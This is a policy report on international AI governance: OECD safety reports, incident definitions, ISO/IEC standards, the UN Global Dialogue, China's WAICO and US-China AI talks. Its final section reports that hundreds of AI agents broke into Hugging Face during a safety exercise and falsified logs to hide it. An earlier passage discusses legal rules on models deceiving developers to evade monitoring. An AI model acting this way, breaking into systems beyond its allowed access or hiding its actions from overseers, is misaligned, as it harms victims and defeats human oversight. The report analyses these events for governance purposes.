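The OECD publishes the answers in full. An OECD analysis from September 2025 covered 20 reports, many of them from Japanese companies such as Fujitsu, NEC and SoftBank. Of the nine developers that the Future of Life Institute tracks, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have filed reports. Meta, xAI and Mistral have not, although all three are based in G7 countries. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba haven't either, and the Institute notes that they are from outside the G7. Developers outside the G7 can still file, as the Israeli company AI21 Labs did.

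The Future of Life Institute describes the scheme as the first globally standardised way for developers to disclose safety practices in comparable detail. The questions are more standardised than the answers, which companies write mostly in their own words. The OECD doesn't check whether the answers are true. A reader can therefore learn that two companies both test their models for hacking skills, but not which model is better at hacking or whether the tests used the same time limit. The reports are most useful as a record of what a company claimed on a given date, which a journalist or regulator could later compare with what it did.

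### What counts as an incident

Reporting rules show similar gaps. The OECD's 2024 definition of an AI incident covers any event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm: injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. The Beijing-based World Internet Conference's definition has nearly the same four parts, so it and the mostly Western OECD already agree on much of the wording.

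The OECD separately defines a "hazard" as an event that could plausibly have led to such harm. Laws in Europe and the United States use a higher threshold because they determine when a company must file a report. The table applies the definitions to the port case, assuming the port kept running. The details of the American laws and the European deadlines come from the Future of Life Institute.

| Definition | What it covers | Time to report | The port break-in |
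|---|---|---|---|
| OECD incident | Actual harm of the four kinds | None | Only if copying the files harmed property or violated rights |
| OECD hazard | Events that could plausibly lead to an incident | None | Yes |
| EU serious incident | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | Probably not |
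| California and New York critical safety incident | Injury or death after theft of model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | No, unless the agent also deceived its developer |

Even two laws with the same definition set different deadlines for a company. Both American states shorten their deadlines to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and New York's law doesn't take effect until January 2027. The rule on deception is unusual because it covers a model's behaviour before anyone is harmed. It applies when a model uses deception to get around its developer's monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A framework meant to catch early signs of lost control would need a similar rule.

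China approaches the problem through cybersecurity rules. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour to report a serious network incident, and most other companies have had four. If the port were in China, its operator would have to report the break-in long before anyone could know that an AI agent was responsible, so the first report would have to leave the cause unspecified.

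Companies also share warnings privately. Four American companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, belong to an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, whose members have agreed to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The group announced in February 2026 that members had shared such information, but did not say which members or what it was about. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of an incident.

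### How an international standard is made

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both based in Geneva, write AI standards through a joint subcommittee, JTC 1/SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies, and each country has one vote. The United States, China, India and Russia are all full members, which makes SC 42 a rare place where all four work on technical texts about AI. Companies have no vote, but they supply many of the experts on national delegations.

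A new standard goes through these steps:

1. A member proposes a subject. Two-thirds of the full members that vote must agree, and at least five must promise to supply experts.
2. A working group of those experts writes a draft.
3. The subcommittee's members comment, and the group revises the draft until there is no sustained opposition on important points.
4. National bodies vote on the draft over 12 weeks. It passes if at least two-thirds of the full members voting are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
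5. ISO and IEC publish the standard, sometimes after a final vote under the same rule.

If 30 full members and six other national bodies vote in the fourth step, the draft needs at least 20 votes from the full members and no more than nine votes against it from all 36 bodies. The United States or China would therefore need nine allies to block it.

Developing a standard usually takes about three years. A standard proposed during the Bletchley summit in November 2023 would appear around November 2026, and work on it would have started before AI agents were in common use. The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Future of Life Institute doesn't expect the matching European standards before August 2027. A voluntary code of practice fills the gap. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral have signed it, xAI has signed only its safety and security chapter,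 and Meta refused. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have taken no public position.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

SC 42's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work, whether it builds frontier models or buys a chatbot. The organisation must have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, keep records, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An outside auditor can certify that it does these things. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025.

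The certificate applies to the management system, not to any model. In the port case, an auditor would check whether the developer had a procedure for assessing its agent's risks, whether staff had followed it and whether managers had reviewed the result. The auditor could approve the procedure even if it allowed ten minutes of testing without hacking tools. The standard contains no hacking test, no limit on dangerous capabilities and no rule that would stop a release, so two companies could both be certified even if one accepted ten times as much risk as the other.

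The standard would still help a technical framework, because inspectors need records to examine and a named person to question. China has adopted it as a national standard, so companies there and in the West can be audited against the same requirements. SC 42 has also published common terms, but they are broad. Its 2022 vocabulary defines an AI agent as an automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve its goals, which might include a smart thermostat.

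### Whether standards are neutral ground

A technical standard can be worth a lot of money to a company, though supporters often present standards as engineering that rivals can discuss when politics has failed. In telecommunications, a company whose patented invention becomes part of a standard can collect royalties from everyone who uses the standard. Safety tests involve fewer patents, but a developer still gains if the official test suits its own model or requires paperwork that smaller competitors can't afford.

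Trade law gives countries a reason to follow international standards. Under the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on technical barriers to trade, members must base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. A rule that follows such a standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade, but a country may have to defend a rule that departs from one. In 2002, Peru won such a case against the EU, which had reserved the name "sardines" for a single species although an international food standard allowed it for others.

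The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency where governments have the formal votes, sets some of these standards. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies, including ZTE and Dahua, were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition. Many countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia adopt ITU standards as policy because they lack the staff to write their own. Critics fear that a company can use the ITU to get dozens of countries to adopt rules that suit its products or its government's ideas about surveillance.

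The trade argument has limits. The agreement covers goods, but a model that customers use over the internet is more likely to count as a service, and WTO rules on standards for services are looser. The WTO's appeals body has also had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a losing government can often avoid a final ruling by appealing. The influence of ITU standards on countries with few experts is probably the more serious concern, and it doesn't depend on any court.

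The United States also seeks advantage. NIST gave promoting American values as an aim of joining the Network, and that aim comes from the government's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan applies it to standard-setting bodies in general and criticises Chinese companies' work on facial recognition. ANSI, an American body, also runs SC 42's secretariat, which organises the committee's meetings and ballots.

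Even so, SC 42 has kept producing standards throughout this rivalry. Its voting rule makes it hard for one country to push through a text that others dislike, and China adopted ISO/IEC 42001 although an American secretariat had managed the work. The standards so far mostly cover vocabulary and management, and agreeing on them didn't require anyone to reveal a model's weaknesses or delay a product. It would be harder to agree on a standard that set a hacking test and a pass mark.

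National standards may also make it harder to agree on a common test. China's main cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has set up a working group on AI safety, which Concordia AI expects could speed up the development of national standards. If Chinese companies build their testing around those standards before SC 42 has a common method, Beijing will have a practical reason to defend them, and American companies will have the same reason to defend their own.

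## What do the UN Global Dialogue and China's new AI organization offer?

Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate and few experts to send to a standards committee. Both the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance and WAICO, the organisation China founded in July 2026, offer them an equal place. Neither has yet published a safety test, an incident rule or a risk threshold.

### The Dialogue's mandate

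The Dialogue grew out of the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments that UN members adopted in September 2024. The General Assembly created the Dialogue by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. No country asked for a vote, so the United States and China both let the resolution pass.

Under its mandate, quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, the Dialogue is a forum for discussing cooperation and sharing lessons so that AI can serve the UN's development goals and narrow digital divides. Its stated purpose does not include preventing severe harm, and the resolution does not cover military AI. But safe, secure and trustworthy AI was one of the first session's four themes. Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* also lists AI's wider effects on society and the gap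 in capacity and access between countries, and the fourth theme was human rights and human oversight.

The president of the General Assembly appoints two ambassadors to chair each session of the Global Dialogue. Afterwards, they publish a summary of what they heard, which no government has to sign. According to Global Network Initiative's *FINAL REPORT MAP AI Event*, Estonia's ambassador Rein Tammsaar, one of the first co-chairs, described the process as preparation, the meeting, and then the summary with its follow-up.

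Four UN bodies share the Dialogue's secretariat, including the ITU, the telecommunications agency. The Dialogue can't write technical standards, but the ITU can, and many developing countries adopt its standards as policy.

### Two days in Geneva

The Global Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Brookings describes all 193 UN members as sitting at the same table, but CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives the UN's count of 163 national delegations, along with more than 3,000 participants and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants. Two other large UN meetings on digital technology were under way in Geneva that week, which may explain some of the difference.

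The UN estimates that 118 countries take no part in the major discussions of AI governance, which leaves only 75 that do. Even by the lowest count, more than twice that many countries came to Geneva.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres opened the session by calling for worldwide controls on AI and wider access to it, according to UN Geneva's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. He also warned about "killer robots", a subject outside the Dialogue's mandate. Brookings reports that he proposed a pledge on child safety, guaranteed access to AI for developing countries, and a 2030 deadline for running all AI data centres on renewable energy.

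The co-chairs found four areas of "emerging convergence", according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI could do a great deal for development if governments weigh its risks and countries gain the capacity to use it, as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions call for sustained investment.
- Human rights need protection throughout an AI system's life, and children need particular protection.
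- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to bring existing efforts together.

None of the four areas refers to biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, although the UN's scientific panel presented its warnings about severe risks at the same session. "Convergence" is the co-chairs' judgement, and there was no vote in which governments could register disagreement.

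Harm to children is the only specific danger on the list. G7 leaders had called for a safer digital space for minors three weeks earlier, so rich and poor countries already share this concern. Child safety could be a practical place to start work on test methods. To find out whether a chatbot gives a child dangerous advice, testers in different countries would need common prompts, translations and scoring rules, as the Network's members did for harmful requests. Such a test would not measure whether a model can break into a port's server, but states could later use the same procedures for a test that did.

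Participants in a Brookings discussion later that month disagreed about what Geneva had achieved. Some saw it as the first real opportunity for governments in the global South to shape AI governance. Others found the talks abstract and doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much in September unless the United States and China cooperated on something specific, such as how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models.

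More technical work took place a day later at the ITU's AI for Good summit, also in Geneva. A workshop continued an ITU study group's work on benchmarks. CAICT, the Chinese think tank that tests domestic models, launched an initiative inviting organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation resources. The Network's members have been doing similar work without China, and nothing prevents one of their institutes from accepting CAICT's invitation.

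The next session is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea as co-chairs. South Korea belongs to the Network and hosted the summit that came closest to shared risk thresholds, so its ambassador could easily put testing on the agenda. This may be the last chance to do so, since the Dialogue's mandate covers only one more session, according to participants in the Brookings discussion. The scientific panel's mandate runs for three years. The United States has no veto in the General Assembly, so a majority could extend the Dialogue over its objections, but an extension wouldn't bring the United States into a framework.

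### Capacity first or safety first

Organisers spent six months consulting governments, companies, researchers and civil society before the Geneva session. In more than 1,500 written submissions, only governments ranked capacity building first, while most other groups chose safety, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026).

The ranking is a rough guide to opinion. People and organisations chose whether to make submissions, and a group that ranks safety second may still care about it a lot. "Safety" could also mean many things, from a hiring system that rejects women to a model that helps someone grow a virus. The ranking therefore doesn't show how many people want rules on severe risks. The ITU also slightly overstates support for continuing the process. It describes a consensus, but the figure it gives is just over 500 submissions, or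 about a third.

Still, only governments can join a framework, and most UN members are developing countries. If a framework focused on severe risks, many of them would have to assign scarce staff to dangers from models that companies build in other countries. They might sign it out of politeness and then do little, so a universal framework has to give them a reason to take part.

Capacity building and safety work sometimes overlap. In the port example, State B needs people who can preserve the server's records, recognise the behaviour of an AI agent and contact the right office in State A. Training them would count as both. So would paying for a small laboratory that tests models in local languages, a task for which Kenya had to rely on Singapore. A data centre for crop forecasts would help State B's farmers but wouldn't help the state investigate the break-in.

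Developing countries have mostly asked for the second kind of help. South Centre's *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a statement from an intergovernmental research body of developing countries, calls for financing, measurable progress and the use of AI for development. Iran's proposals in Geneva included a regional AI academy, a start-up fund and a digital free zone, according to Tehran Times' *Iran becomes a founding member of WAICO*. Governments with these aims would probably see a testing laboratory as a poor substitute for computing power. A framework would have to offer both safety training and wider access, and both would need funding.

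### What WAICO's founders signed

China proposed WAICO on 26 July 2025 and held the signing ceremony less than a year later. The UN took about 21 months to get from the Global Digital Compact to the first session of the Dialogue. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) notes that no country had publicly announced that it would join WAICO before the day of the signing ceremony.

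The table puts together the main terms as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, RCC, Klerk.ru, Tehran Times and Sytnik describe them.

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Aims | Cooperation on AI in line with the UN Charter; wider access to AI technology; safe, ethical and trustworthy AI |
| Scope | Civilian uses |
| Organs | A council of member states and a secretariat, with headquarters in Shanghai |
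| Voting | One vote for each member of the council |
| Money | Annual contributions, donations that the council approves, and income from joint projects |
| Joining | Open to states whatever their political system or values |
| Taking effect | Each state ratifies or accepts the agreement; China is the depositary, which keeps the official documents |
| Technical functions | Harmonising technical standards, making AI products work together, supporting open-source AI |

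Formally, the voting rule is fair to small states, since Dominica, with fewer than 100,000 people, has the same vote as China. If the council decided by simple majority, 20 of the 38 founders could outvote China. But staff may matter more than votes, because the council can vote only on the drafts it receives. The people who write those drafts are likely to work in Shanghai, where China hosts the headquarters, and China will probably supply much of the expertise.

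Safety is one of the organisation's aims but not one of its main technical functions. Interoperability means that systems can exchange data, which a dangerous model can also do. Harmonising standards is more promising, since a standard could define an incident or set the conditions for a test. When China proposed the organisation in 2025, the diplomat Ma Zhaoxu said that it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Guidelines on hacking tests or DNA screening would fit that description. The known terms include no risk thresholds, inspections or duty to report incidents.

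WAICO's support for open-source AI could conflict with a framework for severe risks. Participants in the Brookings discussion thought that China had done more to build capacity abroad by releasing open models than through diplomatic commitments. A university in Senegal can run such a model without paying an American company or asking a Chinese one for permission. But some of these releases may soon lack safeguards against biological misuse, as Casper and Mindermann warned, and a developer can't withdraw a model once people have copied it. The releases that a strict threshold would delay may be the ones that many WAICO members value most.

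This conflict affects only the most capable models. A limit that applied only to models with a dangerous skill would not restrict most open models, including those a school or clinic is likely to need. Members might accept such a limit if they helped set it and it applied equally to American and Chinese companies.

### Ratification and activity since July

Russia's government had accepted the agreement by 18 November, less than two weeks after China ratified it, and ordered the foreign ministry to notify China, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti. Russia normally becomes bound only once China, the depositary, receives that notice, so the 26 November date in Russian reports may be only the date of the government's decree.

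China and Russia are the only founders of WAICO known to have ratified its treaty. Such treaties usually need a fixed number of ratifications to take effect, so WAICO may not yet legally exist for most of its founders.

Chinese officials also describe it as unfinished. On 9 November, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China would push to get the organisation operating, with a focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the global South, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. A few days later, a commentary in China's *Economic Daily* still referred to preparations to set it up. The Beijing meeting that Tehran Times called WAICO's first summit was probably a political gathering ahead of regular work. No standard or guideline has come out of it so far.

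### Rival bloc or supplement to the UN

Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes WAICO as outside the UN system and as a sign of China's ambition to lead on AI standards. The membership and timing fit this reading. No G7 or EU country has joined, and at the Shanghai conference the day after the signing, President Xi Jinping warned against stretching the idea of national security to cover AI. *Waico*, an opinion article in The Business Times, interprets his warning as a plain rebuttal of American policy.

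The same article argues that WAICO could shape how the world uses AI even without formal authority. For example, a ministry might send its staff to Shanghai for training, adopt a Chinese model because it is free, and test it with the tools from the course. It may then require those tools in its purchasing rules. An American developer that wanted the contract would have to pass a Chinese test, even though no treaty required it.

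World trade law could add to this effect. The WTO expects an international standards body to be open to all WTO members on equal terms, and WAICO's lack of political conditions would help it qualify. If it qualified, a country that based its technical rules on WAICO standards could defend them more easily in a trade dispute. But the WTO also expects such bodies to avoid duplicating existing work, and ISO, the IEC and the ITU already write AI standards.

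China presents WAICO as a supplement to the UN. The agreement refers to the UN Charter, and Klerk.ru reports that the organisation treats the UN as its central platform. Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi proposed in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His remarks were friendly, but they aren't an endorsement by UN members. In the same speech he warned that a handful of countries couldn't govern AI, which applies equally to China and the United States.

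The founding states of China's organization can still attend the Global Dialogue, vote in ISO and sign American statements, which is stronger evidence that it is not a bloc against the United States. China has also invited the United States to join, though it may have done so expecting Washington to refuse.

Some participants in the Brookings discussion took a third view, that WAICO is mostly for show. They reasonably criticized its lack of clear commitments, but they were wrong to say that few African countries had taken part. Ten of the 29 original signatories were African, more than from any region except Asia.

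WAICO has hardly begun to work, so on present evidence it is neither a rival to the UN nor a useful addition to it. Its first standards will be better evidence of its role than its charter. If the secretariat sends drafts to ISO or the ITU, where American delegates can comment and vote, WAICO will have strengthened the existing system. If it issues a separate testing standard and members require that standard for public contracts, companies will face two sets of rules.

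### American and Chinese positions

American policy on the UN's role hardened quickly. In 2024 the United States sponsored a General Assembly resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and China sponsored one on capacity building. Each backed the other's text, and the Assembly adopted both without a vote. In August 2025 the United States let the Dialogue resolution pass. A month later Michael Kratsios, the White House official who later led the delegation to New Delhi, told the Security Council that his country rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies.

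In February 2026, the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the 40 members of the scientific panel. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Most US allies voted in favour, so the United States disagreed with them as well as with China.

The United States still sent officials to Geneva in July, but only at working level. At home, a June 2026 executive order created a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing, so the administration is unlikely to accept it from the UN.

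The United States has not refused to measure AI risks with other countries. It belongs to the Network, votes in the ISO and IEC committee on AI (SC 42), and agreed in September to hold bilateral talks with China. It mainly objects to a UN body telling American companies what to do. Washington might therefore tolerate a framework in which the UN convened governments while technical bodies wrote the tests, as long as each state enforced the results at home.

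China, by contrast, wants the UN to have the central role in governing AI. Its 2023 proposal called for an international AI institution within the UN framework. China favours the UN partly on principle, but this also suits its interests. Developing countries have a majority in the General Assembly, where every state has an equal vote, and many of them agree with China that rich countries have too much say over AI.

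Yet China built WAICO separately. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, presents it as a response to the global South's call for help in closing the digital divide. The *Economic Daily* commentary argues that governance is badly fragmented and gives developing countries too little representation. WAICO improves their representation, but as one more organisation it adds to the fragmentation. A new UN agency would have avoided this, but the United States would have opposed it, and it would surely have taken longer to set up.

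### States with ties to both sides

Many governments want help from the United States and China without choosing between them. El Salvador joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain alliance, in late June, less than two weeks before its ambassador Egriselda López co-chaired the UN Dialogue. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said in Shanghai that WAICO could become a leading international institution for AI, three weeks after his country joined the alliance.

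These countries have practical reasons to maintain ties with both the United States and China. Participants in the Brookings discussion reported that many Pax Silica members wanted assurances about access to American frontier models after the US government delayed the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. Some companies had turned to Chinese models because American ones were too expensive or hard to get, and others used both. Relying on either country alone is risky for a government because Washington could cut off access to American models, and future Chinese models might be closed, since Chinese developers have begun to release their models in stages.

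Thirty-five countries, including the United States, signed the American statement on AI opportunity in June, only three fewer than founded WAICO. Like WAICO's agreement, the statement is mostly about spreading AI rather than limiting it. The United States and China are therefore competing to offer other countries technology, and neither has made safety testing a condition of receiving it. Those countries may be reluctant to accept such a condition from anyone else unless both the United States and China adopt it.

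## What have the United States and China agreed?

No framework can be universal without the United States and China, and so far their governments have agreed on very little about AI. Both accept that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 they also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and to set up an incident channel. They have announced no shared safety test, risk threshold or definition of an incident.

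### The talks of 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in California in November 2023 and agreed to start official talks on AI. The first talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the White House and the State Department represented the United States, and a foreign ministry official led the Chinese delegation.

The two governments issued separate accounts of the meeting instead of a joint statement. Both said they had exchanged views on AI's risks and on what each country was doing about them. The American account said the US had also raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese account objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry and said the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. Export controls were therefore a problem from the first meeting. There was no second meeting before Biden left office.

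US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported the agreement and also said that countries should develop military AI prudently.

The nuclear statement is still the most specific AI commitment to appear in both countries' accounts. Both countries probably gave up little by making it, since neither was known to be planning to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The statement does not define "human control". An officer who has four minutes to approve a launch that an AI system recommends is formally in control, but can hardly check whether the system has misread its data. The statement also sets no rule for AI in early-warning systems and gives neither country a way to verify the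 other's compliance.

### From Beijing to Washington

Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025, but official AI talks resumed only in 2026. In May, while the presidents met in Beijing, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two countries would establish an AI safety protocol, according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). He said they could discuss this because the United States was "in the lead".

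In July, Reuters reported plans for an official dialogue. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted to talk because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. The talks were probably easier to start because each side could present them at home as a sign of its own strength.

On 20 September, while in New York for trade talks, Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng, Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer also held "dialogues on AI-related issues" (Zhang, 2026, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*). Bessent said the two sides had agreed on a formal channel with an emergency hotline. They hoped to reach a common view of major risks such as runaway agents, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026).

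Trump and Xi met in Washington four days later. According to the White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), they established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and agreed to create a communication channel for SI incidents. The next exchange would take place by November. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, China's foreign ministry listed nearly the same points but used "AI" rather than "SI" throughout.

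Neither text, as quoted, contains a commitment to a hotline. A "communication channel" could be a telephone line staffed day and night or an email address checked on weekdays.

The two governments also disagree about what to call the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", and Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the term. The Chinese ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people, while the Trump administration uses the term for advanced AI in general. If a future agreement covered only "SI incidents", a government could argue that a break-in by an ordinary AI agent didn't count. Both governments seem to mean the same technology, so a one-line definition would solve this problem, but they haven't published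 one.

The United States and China also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). It is unclear which communication channel they would use if an AI agent entered a military network.

### What each side reported from Shenzhen

Nine days before the next Trump-Xi meeting, Bessent said in New York that he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

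This was one side's expectation. Shi and Liu (2026) covered the same speech for Xinhua in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*. They reported that the dialogue would guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, but did not mention an exchange of testing methods.

Exchanging best practices would also be a modest step. American and Chinese testers could tell each other how many attempts they give a model and how they check an AI judge's scores. Neither side would have to reveal test results or delay a release. In an opinion article for Caixin, Gilad Abiri wants the governments to discuss what developers must do before they release a system, which is a more demanding subject.

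Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit. According to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* (The Straits Times) reports that the Chinese account of the meeting also included a promise of greater cooperation on AI. The United States had not yet published its own account.

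The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Global Times report doesn't mention military decisions. Xi's general remark about human control is compatible with Bessent's claim but doesn't confirm it.

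Even Bessent's wording varied. He first referred to "any military decisions", then to "major military actions", and later to launching a "major military operation". The first phrase could ban a ship's defence system that shoots down incoming missiles by itself, while the last would probably allow it, because shooting down a missile is a military decision but not a major operation. Even the narrowest version, if China confirmed it, would extend the 2024 agreement well beyond nuclear weapons.

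| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Agreed in 2024 | Agreed in 2024 | Agreed |
| A dialogue on AI risks and benefits | Agreed, as the SI Dialogue | Agreed, as the AI Dialogue | Agreed |
| An incident channel | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed, with no published details |
| The term "super intelligence" | Agreed | "Respects" the American wording | Disputed |
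| Exchange of testing practice before release | Bessent expects it | No known statement | Expected by one side |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent says the presidents agreed on it | AI should remain under human control | Reported by one side |

### Whether the dialogue has met

The United States and China have probably held one session of the dialogue, just before their presidents formally established it. China's commerce ministry described the September talks as the two countries' first dialogue on AI, according to a headline on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The White House's reference to a "next exchange" also implies that one had already happened.

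*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article in the Taiwanese outlet United Daily News, reports that He Lifeng and Bessent lead the dialogue and chaired the September session together. It says they set the next session for 27 November and that their teams were discussing the agenda and participants online and in person. A caption in Abiri's article, published on 24 November, still gave November as the date. No other source here confirms the exact day, and it is unclear whether the session took place.

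Bessent and He also run the trade talks, so the AI dialogue has leaders who meet often and report directly to the two presidents. But a dispute over tariffs could easily delay a meeting on AI, and neither man is an AI specialist. Diplomats and White House officials handled AI separately from trade in Geneva in 2024.

Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The known agenda is mostly trade. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two leaders still have to settle tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction and the future of a truce that runs until 10 January 2027. AI may well come up, but neither government is known to have planned a session on it.

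### How the channel would handle the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. They did so during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it, according to VOA, an American state-funded broadcaster. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

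According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible.

Both companies are American, so Washington had no foreign victim to contact. If the agents had instead entered a similar platform in China on the same dates, the two governments would have needed several things that they haven't yet announced.

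The United States and China can warn each other only about AI incidents they know of. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would first have to require large AI companies to report serious incidents.

Parts of such a system exist. China's cybersecurity rules would require the platform to report the break-in within hours. If California's law applied at all, OpenAI would have to report to a state agency by 4 August. No US federal law requires AI developers in general to report such events.

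Going by these dates, Chinese officials could have known about an attack from American servers a week before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an attack wasn't deliberate. A channel that carried only finished reports would be useless during that week. Beijing would also need a way to ask whether the agents came from an American company, and Washington would need a way to get a quick answer from the main developers.

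The September agreement gives no public definition of the incidents that would trigger notice. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what notice each side would give.

The experts VOA interviewed expect different triggers. Triolo thinks a likely one is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country, and the break-in would clearly qualify. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. The break-in might not meet that standard if the agents only copied files.

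A low threshold would give early warning but might fill the channel with minor cases. The governments would also have to decide what counts as a single incident. Nearly 700 agents working together presumably caused one incident, while two unrelated agents that used the same flaw might have caused two.

Technical staff have to be available to answer calls at any hour. Washington is 12 hours behind Beijing in July, so a call made at 3 p.m. in one capital reaches the other at 3 a.m. Greer said that most governments have no AI department for another country to contact, according to ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead*.

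Triolo suggests using existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. In the United States, CAISI already has staff who can test a model and read its records. China could use a state laboratory or its cybersecurity authorities. The agents had falsified some of the logs, so an investigator in either country would have to compare them with records from the victim and the hosting companies. The staff would therefore need the authority to demand records from a company. Neither government has named an office or a contact for this work.

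**Protection of sensitive details.** Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how the governments protect sensitive information. In the altered case, a useful first notice from Washington might include:

- when the agents entered and which internet addresses they used
- whether the company had stopped them
- what data they had copied or changed
- which software needed an urgent repair
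- a statement that no government had ordered the attack.

The notice could leave out the agents' instructions, the design of any unreleased model and the steps of the attack. Deciding what to say about the software flaw is harder, because Chinese engineers need to know about it to fix it, but the same information could help a Chinese hacking team enter networks elsewhere. Washington might first warn the software's maker and tell Beijing as soon as a patch was ready, but that would leave the platform exposed for longer. No rules for handling such information are public.

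Beijing would also have little reason to accept the last item on trust. A government that had ordered an attack could blame a runaway agent, and the falsified logs would make an honest explanation look suspicious. In the real case, an independent investigation published by METR on 26 August found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Such evidence might persuade a rival, but it came more than six weeks after the attack. In a crisis, Beijing would have to decide how to respond long before then.

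For now, the public part of the channel is the promise to create it.

### The case for shared risk levels

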